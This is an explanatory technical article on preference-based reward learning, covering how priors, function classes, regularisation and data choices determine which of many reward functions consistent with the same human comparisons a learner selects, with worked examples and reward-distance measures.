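# How inductive bias and regularisation choose among reward functions that fit the same preferences

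## What does it mean to learn a reward function from preferences?

Preference-based reward learning gives a machine-learning system a goal without anyone writing the goal down. People compare pairs of behaviours or written answers and record which they prefer. A program then uses those records to fit a reward function, which gives each outcome, action or response a number, with higher meaning better. Another system, the policy, learns to score well on that function. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games. Since about 2019, developers have also used it to train language models, including ChatGPT.

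A finite set of preferences never determines a single reward function. Many reward functions agree with every recorded judgement but disagree about cases that nobody judged, and the fitting program returns one of them. Which one it returns depends on factors other than the preferences, such as the kinds of function the program can represent, the penalties its designers chose, the training procedure and, for language models, the pretraining text.

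### Why learn a reward instead of writing one

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, works well when the task already has a reward, like the score in an Atari game, but most useful tasks do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that formula for a clean table. A rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what the person wanted.

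People can often recognise a good result that they could neither specify nor demonstrate. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, a model fitted to comparisons also did much better than one fitted to the true numerical scores. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback worked consistently better.

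A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) turned the technique into a general research programme. It separated learning what to achieve, through a reward model, from learning how to achieve it, through a policy. The programme assumes that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and that a learner can infer a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. The second assumption can depend on which reward function the learner chooses among those that fit the feedback.

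### From comparisons to a trained system

In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The program trained a neural network, the reward model, to estimate the reward function from the judgements so far. It trained the policy on that estimate and took new clips from the policy's behaviour for the person to judge.

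The standard method for language models is similar, as Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Then they collect judgements on pairs of answers to the same prompt and use them to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Finally, they train the answering model to produce answers that score higher. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later developers followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. By 2026, this is one of several stages of training, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

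To fit numbers to choices, the learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It puts the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

where r is the reward function. The last expression is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

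If a reward model gives answer A a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 2, and the probability that the judge prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Preferences therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues simply shifted their learned rewards to average zero.

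The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss in the example is 0.13 if the judge chose A and 2.13 if the judge chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. Two reward functions fit the data equally well when their average losses are equal.

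The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first.

Reinforcement learning does change it, and developers usually hold the change in check with a KL penalty. The policy trains to maximise

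average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π_ref is the model from which it started. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the output probabilities have moved, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability over the policy's own answers. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to increase reward. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. The penalty limits how strongly the policy optimises the learned reward function, but doesn't change that function, which was fixed when the reward model was trained.

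Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert derives the method's loss, which keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref). The policy's probabilities then amount to a reward function, so we can still ask which one training has selected.

### One data set, several reward functions

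Suppose a company collects ten thousand comparisons between answers to factual questions. In every pair, the preferred answer is more accurate, and it is also longer because the accurate answers happened to go into more detail.

A reward for accuracy ranks the preferred answer first in all ten thousand pairs, and so does a reward for length or any mixture of the two. If the gap in accuracy is also proportional to the gap in length across pairs, these rewards can be scaled to give the same Bradley-Terry loss. The judges may have cared only about accuracy, but the records would be the same if they had cared only about length.

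The rules disagree when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. A best-of-n system that rewards length will return the longest of its n candidates, whether or not it is correct. A policy trained on the same reward will learn to pad its answers. Neither the training loss nor a test on more pairs from the same collection would reveal this problem, since those pairs have the same flaw. The example is invented, but Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of training language models this way.

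### Why some bias is unavoidable

In this case, the data alone do not determine whether a learner ends up with "reward accuracy" or "reward length". The choice depends on inductive bias, the machine-learning term for whatever makes a learner return one function rather than another when both fit the data equally well. The usage goes back to Mitchell, whose 1980 definition, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense need not be a fault. According to *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), the useful biases Mitchell had in mind include factual knowledge of the domain and a leaning towards simplicity.

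A learner with no inductive bias, which treats every function that fits its data as equally likely, learns nothing about new cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and the learner sees the correct values for m of them. Exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with those values, and for any unseen input, these functions divide evenly among the k possible values. The learner must therefore give each value a probability of 1/k, just as it would have before seeing any data.

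Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 values, each numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, on the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9. In all, about 288 quintillion functions fit these points.

In reward learning, the inputs are possible answers and the values are levels of reward. The problem is, if anything, worse here, because a comparison shows only which of two rewards is probably higher, never the value of either. A learner that initially assigns equal probability to every possible reward function will do no better than chance at predicting which of two new answers is preferred, however many comparisons it has been trained on.

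So a useful learner has a bias, which can come from several sources. One is a prior, a weighting over possible reward functions that the learner has before it sees the data. If the prior favours reward functions that reward accuracy over those that reward length, the learner will favour accuracy when both kinds fit the comparisons equally well.

The function class is the set of reward functions that the learner can represent. A learner whose only input is the word count cannot return "reward accuracy", whatever the judges do. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes the designer's problem as choosing a class large enough to contain a solution and small enough to generalise reliably from a reasonable number of examples. But size alone does not determine which class to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues build two classes of 361 functions each, one containing f(x) = x and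 the other containing the cubic rule that sends 0 to 9. Both classes are small enough to guard against overfitting (matching the examples closely while failing on new ones), but the three points give no reason to pick one over the other.

Regularisation is a penalty or training restriction that favours some functions that fit the data over others. Christiano and colleagues penalised large squared weights in their reward model, and in some tasks they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They adjusted the weight penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Developers of language models often train the reward model for only one pass through the preference data. They use these measures to prevent overfitting, probably without considering that the same settings can also affect whether the model learns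 to reward, for example, accuracy or length.

The counting argument is limited because it weighs all functions equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems mostly produce data with a short description, and that neural networks are biased towards such data. In their experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights tended to generate low-complexity sequences. If they are right, one general-purpose bias can serve many tasks. This seems a good answer to the worry that learning should hardly ever work. A bias towards simplicity is less help in choosing between a reward for accuracy and a reward for length, because both are regular patterns and length is surely easier to compute.

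### Wrong labels and too little data

Reward models also go wrong for more ordinary reasons, which need different remedies. For example, judges make mistakes, and more careful judging helps. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. On Atari games, a set of human judgements often worked about as well as a 40% smaller set of synthetic judgements computed from the true score. They suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling as possible causes.

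A shortage of comparisons is another ordinary reason, and in this case more data of the same kind helps. On the simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the policy to nearly match one trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 synthetic comparisons it slightly outperformed that policy.

Neither remedy resolves the accuracy-or-length case. Every label in it is correct, and with ten million pairs like the first ten thousand, accuracy and length would still explain the preferences equally well. A pair that sets a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one would break the tie. The range of the comparisons also mattered in the 2017 experiments. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies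 went on indefinitely.

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, with unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model, a learner could recover the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table. No one has that much data, so the reward model must generalise, and they called its inductive bias "a crucial aspect of reward modeling". They also noted that standard networks extrapolate in ways that may not suit a reward. A correct function is easy to define on paper. It gives reward only when the system's whole history of behaviour is acceptable. Whether a given model would learn that function from a reasonable amount of feedback depends partly, they said, on the model's biases.

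They thought that more labels might not be enough, and that designers might also have to supply the right bias. But they suggested that a system might need far less feedback to learn what a user wants if it had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation for other tasks. That was conjecture at the time. Researchers can now test it, because developers routinely start reward models from pretrained language models.

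## Which reward functions fit the same preferences, and when does the difference matter?

Even if judges compared every possible pair of answers an unlimited number of times, several different reward functions would still predict their choices equally well. Researchers then call the reward function partially identifiable, meaning that the data source doesn't determine it uniquely.

Reward functions can also disagree because the data lacks the comparisons that would distinguish them, as in the earlier example of accuracy and length. Adding those comparisons would resolve the disagreement.

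Ambiguity that no data can remove is often harmless, because the remaining reward functions would all lead a system to behave in the same way. Whether they do depends on how the developer uses the reward.

### A constant for every prompt

Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Now add a number C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference

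r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If two reward functions differ only by a term C(x) that depends on the prompt x and not on the response, they have the same training loss, because C(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. For example, C(x) could be 5 for a question about tax and −40 for a request for a poem.

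Adding C(x) makes no difference when a system ranks answers to one prompt. In best-of-n sampling, all n candidates gain the same C(x), so the same candidate is selected. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also keeps the same optimum, because C(x) changes the average reward on that prompt by the same amount for every policy. But the constant would matter if a developer sent every answer scoring below zero to a human reviewer, because that rule compares scores across prompts.

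The difference also matters when developers combine several reward models into an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) did this to make the scores more robust. Suppose models 1 and 2 each give answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 0, while model 3 gives A a 1 and B a 3. The median score is 2 for A and 0 for B, so the ensemble ranks A above B.

Adding 10 to both of model 1's scores and subtracting 10 from both of model 2's changes nothing that a comparison could detect. The scores for A become 12, −8 and 1, and those for B become 10, −10 and 3. The median is now 1 for A and 3 for B, so the ensemble picks B. Model 3 alone determines this choice, only because its constant happens to lie in the middle. Taking the minimum has a similar problem, because the minimum now always comes from model 2. A simple average still works, because the constants shift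 the averages for A and B equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

η × average of [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²

where η is a small positive number. Adding C(x) to both rewards changes their sum by 2C(x) but leaves their difference alone. The penalty can therefore choose the constant without worsening the fit. For a single pair, it turns rewards of 3 and 1 into 1 and −1.

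The penalty has to be small because it can conflict with the data when an answer appears in more than one pair. If judges prefer A to B and B to C, making the rewards in each pair sum to zero would give A and C the same reward. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as toxicity labels, don't need the penalty, because the ratings already fix the zero point.

### A test for harmless ambiguity

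Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) generalise this reasoning in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data the source would generate under it. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same data for both. The data can show which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

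A use of the reward is another function, g. It might return the best answer to each prompt, or the policy that earns the most reward. It too sorts reward functions into groups, each containing the functions that give the same result. If R* is the true reward function and R′ is the learned one, the ambiguity is harmless when

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

for every R′ that the data allow. In other words, each group that the data create must lie entirely inside one of the groups that the use creates.

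In the prompt example, the data can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by some C(x). These functions all rank the answers to a given prompt identically, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer whichever one is used. But they don't all agree on which answers score below zero, so the ambiguity is a problem for the reviewing rule.

The same data can be good enough for one purpose but not for another, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour instead of from stated preferences. A wrong reward function that produces the right behaviour is good enough for imitating the person, but not for finding out what the person wants.

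The framework also shows that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar things open within a single environment. Data from several environments may help more.

### What comparisons of behaviour can determine

Robots and game-playing programs act over many steps, which gives reward functions more ways to agree. The usual model has states, such as positions in a maze, and actions that move the system between them. The reward function gives a number to each transition from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is usually a little below 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

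Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for each transition:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory, the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it. After n steps, the total change in return is γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). The first term goes to zero as n grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

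For example, a robot might earn 1 point for reaching a door. A designer can add a bonus for moving towards the door and a corresponding penalty for moving away. If these adjustments follow the formula, the best route stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons of behaviour would determine about the reward function for two kinds of judge. A noiseless judge always prefers the higher return. A noisy judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula with returns in place of rewards. The learner knows how noisy this judge is (not knowing would create a further ambiguity). The judge may compare whole trajectories, fragments of trajectories, or gambles that each yield one of several trajectories with stated probabilities.

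| What the judge compares | What unlimited comparisons leave open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, with noise | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Rewards for unreachable transitions; shaping with equal potential in all starting states | Yes |
| Fragments of any length, without noise | Rewards for impossible transitions; scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
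| Gambles over whole trajectories, without noise | Rewards for unreachable transitions; scale; shaping with equal potential in all starting states | Yes |

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes provides more information than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. A judge who prefers fragment A to fragment B 51% of the time must find them nearly equal, while one who prefers A 99% of the time must find it much better. A noiseless judge would choose A every time in both cases. If fragments can have any length, the judge can compare one step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and the frequencies then give that step's reward.

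These results are upper limits on what anyone could learn, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the noisy cases depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Real judges won't follow the formula exactly. People also usually compare clips of equal length, not a clip with nothing, and the equal-length restriction alone brings back a harmful ambiguity.

### When more comparisons don't help

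Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons of return can fail to identify the optimal policies even when the data include every possible pair. They describe three situations in which this happens.

The difference between reward functions that fit the same preferences can matter when a noiseless judge compares outcomes. Suppose a system can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky action that wins or loses with equal probability, and a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has an average reward of 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases the judge prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so the comparisons can't show which action is better.

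Noise in a judge's choices would in principle reveal the difference, but the informative choices would be too rare to help much in practice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge would choose safety over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. It would be much easier to ask whether the gamble itself is better than safety, as in the last row of the table.

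The problem can arise even when nothing is random. Suppose a system can finish a task in one step worth −4 or in two steps worth −1 each. The longer route is better because its total is −2. If the two steps were worth −3 each, their total would be −6 and the shorter route would be better. A noiseless judge who compares single steps would make the same choices in both cases, because −1 and −3 are both better than −4.

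Tasks that can end at different times cause problems even when judges are noisy. Suppose an agent in a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1. When a judge compares two clips of n steps each, both returns rise by 2n and their difference stays the same, so the probability that the judge prefers either clip doesn't change.

The agent now does best by never leaving, rather than by going straight to the exit, because each further step earns another point. From five steps away, it originally scored −5 by going straight to the exit and −100 by taking a 100-step detour. Those routes now score 5 and 100. Equal-length comparisons, however many are collected, cannot distinguish the reward function that favours reaching the exit from the one that favours never leaving, so the learner's own biases determine which one it returns.

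Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. With a discount factor γ below 1, this shift is a form of potential shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. When a task can end, potential shaping requires its final states to have a potential of zero, so the agent would receive a one-off reward on ending the task, equal to the value of receiving c forever. A plain constant shift doesn't include that reward, so if c is positive, the agent has less reason to end the task.

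Knox and colleagues found that, with both human and synthetic preferences, reward learning from such comparisons performed catastrophically in their grid tasks unless they corrected for this. They suggest this problem may be partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every episode the same length. Language-model developers mostly avoid the problem because their reward models usually give a whole answer a single score, so a constant doesn't accumulate as the answer gets longer.

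In the remaining situation, the discount is unknown. If judges compare single steps, they don't compare later rewards, so the data contain no information about how much the future should count. Suppose a system can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten steps' time. With a discount of 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.7, so the system should take 1 now. With a discount of 0.99, it is worth about 1.8, so the system should wait. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language-model applications use single-step comparisons. The unknown discount probably matters little for one-off answers, but could matter for a system that plans over a long conversation.

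Knox and colleagues propose a regret model, in which people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones rather than by the reward it collects. Such a judge would prefer the risky action whenever it had the higher expected reward, even after seeing it lose. The three problems then disappear, and unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies.

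In a delivery game with judges recruited online, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the usual model did, and it led to policies that better matched their interests. But it assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which is harder in tasks they don't understand well. If people judge outcomes instead, they will supply the less informative kind of data, whichever model the developer fits.

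Behavioural data can be ambiguous in harmful ways too. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount the future hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of such a person for whom joining a gym is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once at the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, and goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person's behaviour alone doesn't generally reveal enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

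### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. As long as the system can reach A, it does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

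Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards inferred from behaviour. Observed behaviour depends on the average reward for each action, so a learner can move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing that average or the fit. If a new environment changes the probabilities of those outcomes, the average changes too. However small the change in probabilities, for any average reward, some reward function that fits the original data gives the action that average in the new environment.

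The proof doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of fragments, which determine the reward for every possible transition. Those comparisons still leave open the rewards for transitions that were impossible in training but may be possible in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

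### Measuring the distance between reward functions

To study which reward function a learner selects, researchers need to measure how far it is from the intended one. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other is misleading, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the difference large without changing the best behaviour. The difference is also small between two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs, even though they reward opposite behaviour.

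Training a policy on the learned reward function and watching how the policy behaves takes a lot of compute and can miss errors like the A, C, B ranking. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, using a two-step measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

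where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the first term, R(s, a, s′), and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant shift. All reward functions that differ only by shaping end up identical.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

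distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change their correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It is a pseudometric, which means that two functions can be at distance zero without being identical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this as the reason pseudometrics suit reward functions.

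The answer depends on the coverage distribution, the distribution from which transitions are sampled. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a task where a simulated object must move around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere but gives an even larger reward near a false goal, far from the object's starting point and off the best route to the true goal.

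| Source of the sampled transitions | Distance of Mirage from the true reward | Distance of a reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| An expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |

With random or expert behaviour, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences, because neither sample often includes the false goal. Only the mixture shows that Mirage is worse. In training, policies for Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return a system can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, but the guarantee requires the sample to cover the transitions that the optimal policies visit.

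Broad coverage can include impossible transitions. The first step of EPIC, for example, pairs states at random, including pairs that no single action connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function was not trained on such transitions, so its values for them may be inaccurate.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a family of measures that account for how the environment works. These measures remove the effects of shaping and of any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. They then rescale both reward functions to a standard size and measure the distance between them. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what a chosen policy, such as a random one, would do on average.

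Two reward functions have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would lose a lot of return. EPIC provides neither guarantee in this form. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, and rewards can be large even when policies differ little in return.

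The STARC experiments compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC. The improvement is modest, and estimates from samples can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, when the correct distance was 0. The shaped version still ranked closer to the true reward than three reward functions that really were different.

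STARC measures apply to one environment at a time, whereas EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions. EPIC therefore seems better suited to judging how a reward function might perform in an unfamiliar environment, and STARC to judging it in the environment where the system will run. Both need a reference reward function to compare against, and the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks.

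For reward models that score single answers, a natural counterpart to removing shaping is to centre the rewards for each prompt, which eliminates C(x). In the ten thousand pairs from the earlier example, the gap in accuracy is proportional to the gap in length, so after centring, "reward accuracy" and "reward length" are perfectly correlated and the distance between them is zero. The distance rises above zero only when the sample includes answers for which the two gaps are not proportional.

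## How do priors, function classes and penalties pick one reward function?

An example with two weights can show exactly how a learner chooses a reward function when accuracy and length rise together in every comparison.

### Two weights and one equation

Suppose the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its length in words:

r = w_a × accuracy + w_l × length

In every training pair, one answer is 1 point more accurate and 10 words longer than the other, and judges prefer it 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% corresponds to a reward difference of 2, so the best-fitting weights are those with

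w_a + 10w_l = 2

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. For example, (2, 0) rewards only accuracy, (0, 0.2) rewards only length, and (1, 0.1) rewards both, but all three have the same training loss.

The three sets of weights give different predictions for a pair that no judge has seen, in which the correct answer is 1 point more accurate but 10 words shorter than the wrong one. The reward difference is w_a − 10w_l. The model predicts that judges will prefer the correct answer 88% of the time with weights of (2, 0), 50% with (1, 0.1) and 12% with (0, 0.2).

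### How a penalty acts as a prior

A learner with a prior over reward functions can use Bayes' rule to update it on the data:

P(r | data) = P(data | r) × P(r) / P(data)

P(data) is the same for every r. Taking logarithms, the most probable reward function is therefore the one that maximises

log P(data | r) + log P(r)

The training loss, summed over all the comparisons, is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(data | r). So finding the most probable reward function means minimising this summed loss plus a penalty of −log P(r).

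A Gaussian prior on each weight w, centred on zero with variance σ², has a density proportional to exp(−w²/2σ²) and gives a penalty of w²/2σ². Summed over the weights, this is an L2 penalty. A Laplace prior has a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), where b sets its width, and gives a penalty of |w|/b. Summed over the weights, this is an L1 penalty, which often sets some of them to exactly zero. When Christiano and colleagues penalised squared weights, they were in effect assuming that large weights are improbable.

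More data usually makes a prior less important, because the summed loss grows with the number of comparisons and the penalty doesn't. But every point on the line w_a + 10w_l = 2 has the same loss, however many comparisons there are, so even a very weak penalty decides which point the learner returns.

### The same comparisons with different biases

A weak L2 penalty selects the point on the line closest to (0, 0), about (0.02, 0.20). Length alone can produce the whole reward difference with a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the sum of squared weights. Accuracy alone would need a weight of 2, which adds 4. The learner therefore rewards mostly length and predicts that the correct short answer will win only 12% of the time.

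An L1 penalty puts all the weight on length, because 0.2 is less than 2. A designer can reverse the result by removing length from the inputs, which shrinks the function class to rewards that depend only on accuracy, or by keeping length and giving its weight a prior variance 10,000 times smaller than that of the accuracy weight.

Measuring length in tens of words also changes the result. The pairs now differ by 1 in both features, so the equation becomes w_a + w_l = 2. An L2 penalty splits the weight equally between the two features. An L1 penalty no longer picks a single solution, because every division of the weight between them has an L1 norm of 2.

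| Learner | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length, per word | Predicted preference for the correct short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, length in words | 0.02 | 0.20 | 12% |
| L1 penalty, length in words | 0 | 0.20 | 12% |
| L2 penalty, length in tens of words | 1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| L2 penalty, 10,000 times smaller prior variance for length | 1.98 | 0.002 | 88% |
| Length removed from the inputs | 2 | none | 88% |

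The judges and answers are the same in every row. Switching from words to tens of words has the same effect as dividing the prior variance of the per-word weight by 100. So "prefer small weights" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units, and that choice already favours some reward functions over others. Scaling every feature to the same spread, a common practice, corresponds to the 50% row. It treats accuracy and length alike, which isn't what the judges wanted if they cared only about accuracy.

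A developer who tunes the strength of the L2 penalty to prevent overfitting wouldn't find any value that favours accuracy. A stronger penalty shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio at 1 to 10, so the prediction rises from 12% towards 50% and never passes it.

A weight penalty should favour properties that the language model's final internal state represents with larger numbers, because the reward model's last layer needs only a small weight to use them. Nobody chooses the scale of these numbers. Program length, another measure of simplicity, also depends on representation, because it varies with the programming language.

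Removing an input is the most dependable fix in the table, but the designer has to know which input to remove. Removing length also prevents the learner from rewarding it when people do want more detail. And if the remaining inputs include something related to length, such as the number of paragraphs, the learner can use that instead.

### Choosing a reward that explains behaviour

Researchers had already met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy, because the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere is always in the set, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

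Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. If a person always turns left at a fork, rewards of 0 for both paths fit, as do 1 for left and 0 for right, but 1 for left and −1 for right also fit and give a larger margin. The size of the rewards needs a limit, since doubling every reward doubles the margin. This rule eliminates the zero reward, but turning left doesn't show that the person would mind going right very much.

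The same authors' algorithm for a fully known policy returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, as Ramachandran and Amir prove in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). By the derivation above, this prior amounts to an L1 penalty on the rewards of the states, so the algorithm favours reward functions that are nonzero in only a few states.

Ramachandran and Amir's method allows for an expert who makes mistakes. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's long-run value under a candidate reward function and α is the learner's confidence in the expert. The designer chooses the prior to suit the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals. For adventure games, they built a prior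 that relates the rewards of neighbouring states. For example, whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the player has picked up the treasure.

After fixing a prior, a learner still has to reduce a distribution over reward functions to one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average, and prove that the best policy for it has the lowest expected loss over the distribution. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue for the most probable reward function.

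Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere, so the best policy is to keep trying to move right. The learner sees the correct action in every state and has to estimate the rewards at the two ends. Even with priors centred on the true values, the best policy for the average reward function takes the wrong action at the left end, while the most probable reward function gives the correct policy.

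The two results are compatible. The average includes reward functions under which the expert was mistaken, so it can fall outside the set of reward functions that explain the behaviour. That is reasonable if the expert might be mistaken, but not if the demonstrations are known to be correct.

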